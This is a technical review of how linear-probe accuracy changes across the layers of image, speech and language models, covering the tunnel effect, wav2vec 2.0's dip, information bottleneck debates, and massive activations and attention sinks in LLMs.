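The March paper's measure of shift is rough. It ranks datasets by the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, but that accuracy also depends on how hard the images are to classify, and noise makes any image harder. In a cleaner test in the November paper, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption got stronger, the most accurate probes came from earlier layers. They still describe their findings as observational, because the models differ in architecture, training objective and data.

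The November paper covers nearly 90,000 probes across 18 datasets and 15 image models, which range from 22 million to 7 billion parameters. This time the probes used the average of the image patches and left out the classification token. The table compares the final block's output with the best combination of layer and module (a component inside the block) for the 307-million-parameter model in each family. The Quickdraw dataset consists of simple line drawings.

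| Model | CIFAR-10 | Quickdraw | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% → 96.1% | 43.5% → 47.6% | 66.0% → 70.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% → 99.1% | 59.6% → 68.0% | 78.0% → 80.4% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% → 98.9% | 61.0% → 68.0% | 79.8% → 81.5% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% → 98.4% | 60.7% → 67.6% | 79.4% → 81.2% |

These gains are upper bounds because a 24-layer model has 192 possible locations, and choosing the best by test accuracy favours lucky results, especially on the datasets with only 2,000 test images. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain of seven or eight points on Quickdraw, which has 34,500 test images. Odonnat and colleagues also report that gains are larger on datasets where the final block does worse (a rank correlation of 0.87). Part of this correlation is expected, since a dataset on which the final block scores 99.7% can gain at most 0.3 points.

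The best layer depends on the module. In the March paper, the activations inside the feedforward network gave the best probes on most of the corrupted datasets. On images with speckle noise, probes on these activations reached 63.4% at their best layer, against 59.8% for the block's output. Their accuracy fell sharply in the final layers, while accuracy on the block's output declined more gently, probably because the residual stream still carries what earlier blocks added to it. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the output gave better probes, at 92.1% against 85.3% for the feedforward activations.

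In the November paper, searching across layers while probing only each block's output captured 31.9% of the available gain on average. The same search using the feedforward activations captured 78.1%. Always probing these activations in the final block captured 41.9% without any search, but it lowered average accuracy on the smallest ViT from 61.8% to 55.2%.

Odonnat and colleagues tested whether the feedforward activations do better because they have more dimensions. They probed the vector just before the activation function, which is equally wide, and it did worse than the block's output. However, this vector is a linear function of the normalised residual stream, so its extra dimensions give a linear probe nothing new. A stronger control would pass the stream through random weights and then an activation function to produce a vector of the same width.

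### Perception Encoder: strong features before the output

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer image model with 1.9 billion parameters to match images and videos with their captions, then froze it and tested its layers on many other tasks. The results show the same late decline, but they aren't strictly depth curves, because most of the readouts were more elaborate than linear probes, such as an object detector or a language model trained on top of the features.

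The best layer varied by task. Tracking objects between video frames worked best at layer 32, detecting objects and estimating depth around layer 40, and answering questions about images at layer 47. Performance usually dropped quickly after the peak, though less so on tasks that resembled caption matching.

Bolya and colleagues traced the earlier peak in tracking performance to a change in attention. Up to layer 32, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings. At layer 33, a few background patches became global tokens that all the others attended to, much like the background patches that store whole-image information in DINOv2. Their tracking method can't use this global information because it compares patches directly, without a trained readout. Tasks with a trained readout, which can use it, peaked later.

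Bolya and colleagues think the last layers act as a decoder that turns general features into the single vector needed for caption matching. To bring the useful features to the output for language tasks, they retrained the model in four steps:

1. They removed the last three layers and connected layer 47 to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, through a two-layer network.
2. They trained only this connecting network, on one million image–text pairs.
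3. They trained all three parts together on 70 million examples to predict the next token of text.
4. They detached the image model and used it on its own.

After the retraining, the last layer was the best in every category of language task tested. When attached to a larger language model, the retrained image model scored an average of 72.4 on reading charts and documents, compared with 60.8 for the original model. The original model was using its best intermediate layer, so the retraining improved the features as well as moving them to the last layer.

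The choice of layer 47 mattered even though the image model's weights could change during training. In a shorter trial, connecting the language model to layer 50 instead lowered the average score from 78.1 to 75.9, mostly because of lower scores on charts and documents. For spatial tasks such as detection, Bolya and colleagues instead trained the model's output to match its own frozen features, and added training targets from the segmentation model SAM 2 to preserve local detail.

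### What pulling a class together does to a probe

The proposed explanation for the tunnel effect is that late layers shrink the differences within each class, because the classifier's training loss is lower when examples of the same class lie close together and far from other classes. Keeping dog breeds apart doesn't help a network that only has to recognise dogs, but a probe can't distinguish the breeds without those differences. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, every example ends up at the average of its class.

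Masarczyk and colleagues observed this pattern in VGG-19. Across the layers of the tunnel, the examples of each class moved closer to their centre, and the centres of different classes moved apart. The numerical rank, which is the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably, fell to about ten, the number of training classes.

However, a linear probe can compensate for a shrunken difference by using larger weights. Suppose that $t = \pm 1$ is the training class, $s = \pm 1$ is a difference within the class, and $n$ is unrelated Gaussian variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. A late layer multiplies $s$ by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1. If it leaves $n$ alone, the representation is $(t, cs + n)$, and the best possible accuracy for $s$ is

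$$\Phi(c / \sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy is almost 100% at $c = 1$, 84% at $c = 0.25$, and 58% at $c = 0.05$. But if the layer shrinks $n$ by the same factor, the representation is $(t, c(s + n))$, and accuracy stays near 100% for any $c$ above zero.

Collapse hurts an ideal linear probe only if the difference between the probed classes shrinks more than the variation around it, or disappears. A real probe can also fail because a penalty on large weights, or too little training, keeps it from learning weights large enough to use a small difference.

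The fall in rank could mean that some directions were lost or only that their variance shrank. The rank excludes directions with less than a thousandth of the largest variance. A direction with 3% of the largest standard deviation falls just below that threshold, but a probe might still be able to read it. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training the probe would help distinguish shrinkage from loss.

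### Probes that learn the wrong direction

Retraining the probe on different data sometimes removes most of the decline in accuracy at late layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, kept the classes the same but changed the data in other ways. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the background is misleading in the remaining images. The score is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background.

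| Data used to train the probe | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 86.7% | 79.4% |
| Images from the shifted distribution | 94.0% | 93.9% |

Layer 8 is the last layer before the classifier. Accuracy drops by more than seven points between the layers when the probes are trained on the original images, but hardly at all when they are trained on shifted data. Layer 8 therefore still represents the type of bird in a linearly decodable form, and the probe trained on the original images did worse there because it learned a less suitable direction.

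This doesn't explain every loss. On a coloured version of the MNIST digits, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points even when the probes had plenty of shifted training data. In a vision transformer, the difference was only 1.1 points. Nonlinear probes gave similar results overall, so the losses probably don't arise mainly because the probes are linear.

### Why collapse predicts a late decline and not a dip

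If late layers pull the examples of each training class together, probe accuracy on new classes should fall and not recover before the output. In a network without skip connections, a later layer cannot restore a difference between images that an earlier layer has erased. It could amplify a difference that has only shrunk, but that would spread out the examples of each training class, and training does not reward this.

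The curves mostly agree with this prediction. Odonnat and colleagues describe the curves for strongly shifted data as concave, which means they have a single peak and no dip. Fine-tuning and the retraining of Perception Encoder moved the best layer to the end, but both changed the weights, so they don't show accuracy recovering across the layers of a single network.

In ResNet34, the numerical rank spikes at layer 29, at the end of the network's second-to-last stage, which wouldn't happen if the rank collapsed steadily. A higher rank doesn't guarantee better probe accuracy, but the spike suggests that a partial recovery may be possible in residual networks.

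Class collapse also can't fully explain the results for DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose training uses no class labels. Their intermediate layers still clearly beat the final one on Quickdraw. A broader explanation is that late layers specialise in whatever the training objective requires. This does allow a dip in accuracy, because a model that must reproduce details of its input may compress them in the middle layers and make them easy to read again near the output.

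## Speech, text and image models trained to predict their own input

Some of the best-documented dips in probe accuracy come from models trained without labels to predict a hidden part of a recording, sentence or image, or to pick it out from alternatives.

### A dip in wav2vec 2.0

wav2vec 2.0 is a speech model. Seven convolutional layers turn the raw sound wave into a sequence of short frames, and a transformer with 12 or 24 layers then lets each frame draw on the rest of the recording. In training, the model has to tell the true content of a masked stretch of speech from a set of distractors.

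Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, traced several properties through the layers of a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. Information about phones (individual speech sounds, such as the vowel in "my") was about equally strong at layer 11 and at layers 18 to 19, but weaker in between. Information about word identity stayed roughly level from layer 12 to layer 18. The match with GloVe vectors, which represent word meanings learned from text, was best around layers 14 to 16, in the middle of the dip in phone information. Pasad and colleagues suggest that these layers extract the most contextual information and retain less phonetic detail.

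The dip did not appear in the 12-layer model or in a 24-layer model trained on only 960 hours of speech. Pasad and colleagues therefore attribute it to the larger training set rather than the model's size. This is plausible, but they had only one trained model of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

### Clusters and correlations instead of probes

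None of these curves shows probe accuracy. Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid training classifiers, because the results can depend on how one designs the classifier. They measured phone information at each layer in three steps:

1. They averaged the layer's vectors over the middle third of each phone, leaving out the outer thirds, where neighbouring sounds blend in.
2. They sorted about 187,000 of these averages into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without looking at their labels.
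3. They assigned about 7,600 new examples to the nearest cluster and calculated the mutual information between cluster number and phone label.

With 39 phones, the highest possible score is 3.6 in natural-log units. Scores typically varied by less than 0.07 across four samples of the data.

The cluster number is a crude summary of the vector, so this score, like a probe's, is roughly a lower bound on the information in the vector. But clusters and linear probes miss different information. In the two-bit example, where layer 2 holds $(ab, b)$, k-means with four clusters would find the four corners of the square and recover the full bit about $a$, while a linear probe recovers nothing. A linear probe can do better when a label affects only a direction with little variance, because the probe can give that direction a large weight. The same direction has little effect on the k-means clusters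 because it contributes little to the distances between vectors. A dip in the clustered score could therefore mean only that other properties, such as word meaning, came to dominate those distances.

Their second measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is closer to a linear probe. Given a layer's vector $h$ and some other vector $y$ for the same stretch of speech, it looks for the two weighted sums that correlate best,

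$$\rho_1 = \max_{v,\,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top h,\; w^\top y),$$

then for the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The final score is a weighted average of these correlations, with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues compared each layer with word vectors that mostly reflect how a word sounds, and this curve also dipped around layers 13 to 17. Since CCA relies on linear readouts, an ordinary linear probe for phones would probably dip there too, although they did not train one.

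A follow-up, *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022), tested the link with prediction accuracy more directly. It used CCA to score each layer against phone and word labels, and also trained a prediction model on individual layers for five tasks, from recognising phones to classifying a speaker's intent. Across ten combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between a layer's word score and its task performance averaged 0.90. The exceptions included layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model, where training for speech recognition failed to converge despite a fairly high phone score of 0.6.

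### Why the late layers grow similar to the input again

Pasad and colleagues also used CCA to compare each transformer layer with the transformer's input, which is the output of the convolutional layers. In wav2vec 2.0, similarity fell with depth and then rose again. This pattern resembles that of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Similarity rises because the training task requires the model to identify the true content of a masked stretch. To do that, the model must produce something that resembles the stretch, so its late layers turn contextual information back into local acoustic detail, a large part of which is phones.

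The 2022 comparison of 11 speech models supports this explanation, because the return varied with the models' training targets. It was most prominent in models that have to recover the local input features, such as wav2vec 2.0. It was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, which have to predict a cluster number computed from an intermediate transformer layer, and phone and word information peaked nearer the output in these models. Two versions of HuBERT provide a cleaner contrast, because their tasks had the same form and differed in the target. The first version learned to predict clusters of simple acoustic features, and the second learned to predict clusters from an intermediate layer of the first. Phone information peaked at a lower layer in the first version. In an untrained network, the representations barely changed from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

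FaST-VGS is an exception, because it was trained only to match speech with images but also showed the return. Pasad and colleagues could not explain why. Its developers started from the first layers of a trained wav2vec 2.0 model, so some of the pattern may be left over from that model's training.

Fine-tuning also changes the target. When wav2vec 2.0 learns to transcribe speech into characters, its late layers keep growing less similar to the input instead of becoming more similar to it again. In the large model, fine-tuning improves information about words throughout layers 19 to 24, but does not always improve information about phones. The original late layers were too specialised to be a good starting point for transcription. Pasad and colleagues reset the last three layers of the 12-layer model to random values before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech, which lowered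 its word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting the last layer lowered it only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

In the original model, at least one of the last two layers often departs from the trend of the layers before it. This departure disappeared when Pasad and colleagues masked the input as in training and measured only the masked stretches. Compared with unmasked input, phone and word information was higher in the last two layers and lower in all the others. A depth curve can therefore depend on whether the model is doing its training task when it is measured.

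### The same text model with three training targets

The speech models differ in several ways besides their targets. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained six-layer transformers of the same design, on the same sentences and from the same initial weights, for three tasks:

- A next-token model predicts each token from the ones before it.
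- A masked model, like BERT, sees the whole sentence with some tokens hidden or replaced, and has to name the original tokens.
- A translation model passes the final vectors of the English sentence to a second network, which writes the German or French version.

"The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" measured how much a token's vector at each layer reveals about which token it is. As in the speech study, it sorted the vectors into clusters and calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens, using 10,000 clusters for occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. This information fell steadily with depth in the next-token model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers.

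Voita and colleagues checked the result without estimating mutual information. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of its ten most similar words, such as "is" with "are" and "was", and counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves looked very similar to the mutual information curves. The findings also held for both language pairs, training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, and different random initialisations.

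Each curve can be predicted from the model's training target. The next-token model has to output the following token, so in its upper layers the current token is useful only as evidence for the next one. A translation has to cover every source word, so preserving word identity helps the translation model. The masked model has to output the token at the current position, so information about that token's identity returns in the last layers. This information can still decline in earlier layers because the visible token is sometimes a random replacement during training, and the surrounding words are then better evidence of the original.

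In ordinary text, a masked model's input token and correct output token are the same, so one can't tell whether late layers restore the input or predict the answer. Voita and colleagues separated the two by looking only at positions where they had replaced the token at random. There, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the correct token rose. The upturn in ordinary text therefore occurs because the model's prediction, which matches the input, becomes readable.

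| Model | What it has to produce at each position | Information about the current input in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | The masked stretch of input features | Returns, except in the last two layers |
| HuBERT, WavLM | A cluster number from an intermediate layer | Returns less |
| Masked text model | The original token | Returns in the top two layers |
| Next-token text model | The following token | Keeps falling |
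| Translation encoder | Vectors for a second network to read | Falls slightly |

Other properties in the same models followed different curves. In the masked model, information about neighbouring words rose until the second layer and then declined, and information about a word's grammatical role also declined in the higher layers. In the next-token model, information about the preceding grammar rose at first, then declined as information about what comes next replaced it. A single model can therefore show a dip for one property and a late decline for another. These models were small by current standards, and larger next-token models may behave differently.

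### Image and audio generators peak before the output

Researchers usually probe image generators for the class of the image, which the models never have to predict. If the training target explains why probe accuracy changes across layers, accuracy should rise in the layers that determine what the image contains, then fall in the later layers that produce low-level detail. Several generators show this pattern.

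In *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) converted each image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192, and trained a transformer called VIM to predict the codes one after another. They averaged each block's vectors over all positions and trained a linear probe on the result to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Probe accuracy peaked at block 15 of 36 in the large model, with 73.2%, and at block 10 of 24 in the smaller one, with 65.1%. In the smaller model, accuracy rose quickly before the peak and fell in the last few blocks. They compare the first part of the network to an encoder that extracts meaning and the second part to a decoder that turns it back into image codes.

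Probe accuracy declines in VIM's late layers even though Yu and colleagues trained and probed it on ImageNet. The decline therefore can't come from a difference between the pretraining images and the probed ones, which Odonnat and colleagues found to be the main cause in their image models. A mismatch between the training target and the probed label seems to be enough to cause it.

AIM predicts the pixels of the next image patch, and its accuracy declines much more gently. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, found the best features about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, ImageNet accuracy was 84.0% at layer 20 and 82.4% at the last layer. In the three smaller models, the gap was between 0.9 and 1.7 points. The probes were not strictly linear, because they learned how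 much weight to give each patch before classifying. The decline might have been larger with a linear probe on the plain average of the patches.

The design of AIM probably contributed as well. During training, 12 small feedforward blocks sit between the transformer and the pixels, and El-Nouby and colleagues discard them afterwards. They suspect that these blocks do the low-level processing that the last transformer layers would otherwise do. In a smaller model trained on ImageNet, strictly linear probes reached 64.0% accuracy without the extra blocks, 65.3% with 6, 68.1% with 8 and 70.0% with 12.

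However, a small prediction head does not prevent a decline. In *Listening Forward*, Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained NAPE, a transformer with a three-layer prediction head, to predict the next patch of a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A linear probe for sound categories scored highest at layer 2 of 12 in the small model, layer 6 of 12 in the medium one and layer 11 of 24 in the large one. By the last layer, its score had fallen 3 to 5 points from a peak of only 19 to 20 out of 100.

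Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, varied the prediction target in a six-block transformer that reads an image patch by patch. In the main version, the output is trained to point in the same direction as the embedding of the next patch. Hong argues that this embedding is a shallow function of a few pixels, so the last blocks have to discard much of the information about the whole image that the middle blocks computed. The table gives linear probe accuracy at the best block and at the output.

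| Training target | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the next patch | 87.3% (block 2) → 77.2% | 32.2% (block 3) → 28.2% |
| Pixels of the next patch | 89.6% (block 2) → 87.1% | 33.4% → 33.4% |
| Embedding of the current patch | 50.1% (block 4) → 45.6% | 31.2% (block 4) → 22.4% |

The pixel target causes little or no drop in probe accuracy, although pixels are no deeper than an embedding. This is probably because the pixel target constrains less of the output. The embedding target fixes the direction of the entire 192-number output vector. For the pixel target, a trained linear layer predicts only 49 numbers on MNIST or 48 on CIFAR-10 from the output, so most directions remain free to carry information about the class. Hong's comparison therefore changes both the target and the layer before it.

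The experiment is also very small, and Hong trained each version only once and briefly. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 91.6% on MNIST and 32.1% on CIFAR-10, so the transformer added little or nothing that a probe could use. The probe read the last patch's vector, which the main version's loss never uses because there is no next patch to predict. The ten-point drop on MNIST is too large to be test-set noise, but the exact position of the peak means little.

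### The information bottleneck

Information bottleneck theory offers a more general account of why networks would discard information. Naftali Tishby and colleagues formulated the underlying problem in 1999. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label to predict and $T$ a representation computed from $X$. The best representation minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalises all the information $T$ retains about the input, the second rewards the information it retains about the label, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight.

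Suppose the input is two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the label is $a$. A representation that keeps both bits has 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the quantity to be minimized is $2 - \beta$. It is $1 - \beta$ if the representation keeps only $a$, and 0 if it keeps nothing. So for any $\beta$ above 1, the best representation keeps $a$ and drops $b$.

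From 2015 onwards, Tishby and others applied this idea to deep networks, proposing that each layer retains less about the input than the one before while preserving what matters for the label (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*). In the example, a probe for $b$ would then get worse with depth and end at chance.

This fits a late decline, but it cannot explain a dip. By the data processing inequality, if a whole layer has lost $b$, no later layer can recover it. For the same reason, the theory doesn't predict rising probe accuracy for the label itself. Voita and colleagues could use the theory for their masked model because they looked at single tokens. They point out that an entire layer could not lose information and then recover it, and conclude that a token's vector regains information from other tokens in the context.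 Their measurements don't rule out that the information stayed in the same vector in a form that the clusters did not pick up.

### The dispute over compression

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training compresses the input. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked a small network during training and reported two phases, a short one in which the layers gained information about the label and a much longer one in which they lost information about the input. This was surprising because the training loss has no term for compression. They also argued that compression helps networks to generalise.

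Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the second phase depends on the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues retrained the same network with ReLU, which has no upper limit, it performed about as well but showed no compression. They attributed the compression seen with tanh to how both groups estimated mutual information, which was by sorting activations into bins. As the weights grow during training, tanh pushes more activations close to −1 or 1, where they share the outermost bins, so the estimate falls.

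According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the original authors replied that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites several groups that observed compression in ReLU or convolutional networks, including one that used ResNets on ImageNet. But *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by studying networks whose activations take only a limited set of values, so that mutual information can be calculated exactly. They found compression consistently only in the output layer, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023).

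Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that in a network without randomness, with a smooth one-to-one activation such as tanh, different inputs normally lead to different activations. The mutual information between input and layer is therefore constant (or infinite, for continuous inputs) and cannot fall during training. Any change in the measured value comes from grouping activations into bins to estimate it. For example, suppose four equally likely inputs produce activations of 0.91, 0.93, −0.91 and −0.93. The activation identifies the input exactly, so it contains 2 bits of information about the input. With bins of width 0.1, the first two inputs share one bin and the last two share another, so the estimate is 1 bit.

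The bins do detect a real change, as inputs of the same class move closer together. Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and others confirmed this by adding random noise to every unit, which makes mutual information a meaningful quantity. Mutual information did fall during training in these noisy networks, because the noise makes inputs that lie close together harder to distinguish. The apparent compression is therefore largely the clustering of classes that Masarczyk and colleagues measured in image classifiers, and a linear probe may still be able to tell the clustered inputs apart.

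The general claim about compression has not held up well. The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the results inconsistent, and *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* cites an earlier review in which Geiger considers the absence of compression more likely. However, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that Saxe and colleagues reject only a universal compression phase at the end of training, not compression altogether. Most of this work also tracks how layers change during training, so it provides little evidence about the shape of a curve across the layers of a finished model.

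### Harder to read, but not destroyed

The bottleneck idea is still useful in a weaker form. A label tends to become easier to read where the model needs it to predict its next training target, and harder to read where the model computes something else. Probe accuracy can therefore dip without any information being lost. Layers 18 and 19 of wav2vec 2.0 compute their values from the layers below, so the phone information that reappears there must have been present in layers 13 to 17.

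It is less clear where the phone information was at layers 13 to 17. Attention may have spread it over neighbouring frames, which Pasad and colleagues call de-localisation. Or it may have stayed in the same frames, along directions that contribute little to the clusters and correlations. Training a linear probe on a window of frames around each phone at these layers would help decide between the two possibilities, as would blocking attention between frames from layer 13 onwards to see whether the phone information still returns.

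A third possibility is that the masked text model doesn't store a predictable word at all. If the surrounding words leave little doubt that the missing word is "Wars", the model can infer it from them again.

For the image generators there is no recovery to argue from, so the lost accuracy could reflect either real loss or recoding.

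## Language models whose compressed middle layers probe best

In next-token language models, information about the current word fades with depth. Probes for other properties, such as the topic or sentiment of a whole text, also often do poorly on the last layer. Several studies have found that these probes do best near the middle of the network, although other models have weak middle layers. By one popular measure, the activations in the strong middle layers are extremely compressed, with almost all of their squared length along one direction. A single token causes most of this compression, which usually need not reduce probe accuracy.

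### Thirty-two tasks at every layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included the next-token transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the masked model BERT, and Mamba, which processes text recurrently instead of with attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around half depth.

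MTEB trains a linear probe for only ten of the 32 tasks, the classification tasks. The others involve clustering texts, ranking them, or judging how similar two texts are, mostly by comparing their vectors directly. A layer can do badly at these because all its vectors share a large common component, which a trained probe could learn to ignore. The 2% to 16% gain therefore doesn't reflect linear decodability alone.

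Skean and colleagues attribute the result to a balance between keeping information and discarding noise, an idea from information bottleneck theory. Their main evidence is that Pythia's token vectors are much less spread out in the middle layers than at either end.

### Matrix-based entropy

To measure this spread, we can stack the vectors of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ describe how the rows' squared length divides among perpendicular directions. The largest total that any single direction can hold is $\sigma_1^2$, the largest total for a direction perpendicular to that one is $\sigma_2^2$, and so on. Together they add up to the total squared length $\|X\|_F^2$, so each direction has a share $p_j$, and matrix-based entropy is the ordinary entropy of these shares:

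$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The entropy $H$ is $\log r$ if the squared length is spread evenly over $r$ directions, and zero if it all lies along one direction, so $e^H$ can be thought of as the effective number of directions.

Skean and colleagues calculate two versions of entropy. Prompt entropy uses the tokens of one text, and it dips in Pythia's middle layers. Dataset entropy uses one averaged vector for each of many texts. A probe that classifies whole texts depends on how these averages differ between texts, which prompt entropy doesn't measure. Skean and colleagues prove a link between the two versions, but their proof assumes that all the token vectors have the same length, which is far from true in the middle layers of many models.

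There are other reasons to doubt that low prompt entropy makes a layer good. Intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, where the entropy curve is much flatter. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two versions fine-tuned to produce better text vectors, and found higher entropy in one and lower entropy in the other. The strong association they report between entropy and task scores across the layers of a small Pythia model does not show that low entropy causes high scores, because any two smooth curves that both bend near the middle of the network will be strongly associated, whatever the cause.

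### How one token causes the compression

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the low entropy to massive activations, which are activations thousands of times larger than is typical. Their account has five steps:

1. In an early layer, the feedforward network adds a massive activation to the first token's vector.
2. The residual stream carries it through the following layers.
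3. The first token's squared length now exceeds that of all the other tokens combined, so one singular value dominates and the entropy collapses.
4. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which makes it an attention sink. A head's weights have to add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Attending to the first token is the next best thing, because what the head copies from there is close to zero.
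5. Near the output, the lengths of the token vectors become similar again, and the entropy recovers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the timing in six models on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. The correlation with attention sinks was weaker, at 0.58. In the smallest Pythia model, the transition came at layer 5 whatever the input.

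Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, located the blocks responsible, counting attention and feedforward blocks separately. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 creates the massive activation, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. The feedforward block that creates it works roughly as a squaring device. If $s$ is a particular direction and $h$ is the block's normalised input, a few output coordinates are close to

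$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda$. Those coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they all grow together, and only for the rare token whose vector points that way.

Massive activations are common but not universal. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found activations that were above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same vector in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest value was nearly 700,000, in Gemma 3 27B, while three of the four Qwen3.5 models did not meet these criteria because their activations were too small overall. Models also differ in how activations change with depth. Activations in Qwen2.5 jump early and then stay level, while in Qwen3.5 and the Gemma models they build up gradually and often peak late. We should therefore not expect every language model to have a sharp valley in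 entropy across its middle layers.

### The bound on the largest singular value

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation has to cause compression. Let $M = \|x_0\|^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first token (it is the average squared cosine of the angle between them, with longer vectors counting for more). Then

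$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

No direction can hold more squared length than $\sigma_1^2$, so we can prove that $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$ by finding one direction that holds $M + \alpha R$. The first token's direction does, because it holds all of that token's squared length, which is $M$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the other tokens' squared length, which totals $R$.

Suppose the first token has length 1,000 and is followed by 100 tokens of length 10, none of them aligned with it. Then $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $R = 100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0$. The top direction's share is at least

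$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}010{,}000} \approx 0.990.$$

The entropy is highest if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 100 directions, which gives

$$H \le -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log 100 \approx 0.010 + 0.046 + 0.046 \approx 0.10 \text{ nats},$$

where nats are natural-log units. With 101 tokens, the maximum possible entropy is $\log 101 \approx 4.6$ nats. The matrix effectively has 1.1 directions instead of 101.

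But the calculation doesn't show how the 100 ordinary tokens are arranged. They could all be perpendicular to one another, in which case deleting the first row would raise the entropy from 0.10 to 4.6 nats. The measure also depends on the length of the text. Increasing the number of ordinary tokens from 100 to 1,000, without changing any of the existing tokens, lowers the first token's share to 91% and raises the limit on the entropy to 0.93 nats.

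In the middle layers of the small Pythia model, the measured entropy nearly equaled the theoretical limit. The alignment term contributed very little, so the length of the first token's vector accounted for nearly all of the compression.

### Removing the massive activation

To test cause and effect, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B after deleting only what the first layer's feedforward network adds to the first token.

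| Middle layers of Llama 3 8B | Unchanged | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Share of heads with a sink on the first token | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| First token's length relative to other tokens | about 100 times | at most twice |

The entropy figures are hard to interpret because the text gives them in bits, while the plots label the axis "normalised entropy". If they are normalised, the entropy after the deletion is about half its maximum. If they are in bits, 0.5 is only 1.4 effective directions, and the tokens are still heavily compressed. Either way, the massive activation clearly causes a large part of the compression in this model. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted all of them.

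The link to attention sinks is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which the sinks persisted after the compression disappeared. Sun and colleagues showed that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. They could also suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

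### Class probes peak early, next-token prediction improves to the end

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues fit these results into a theory they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85% of depth, the massive activation compresses the representation, and attention sinks nearly stop the mixing. In the last 15%, the model refines its prediction of the next token.

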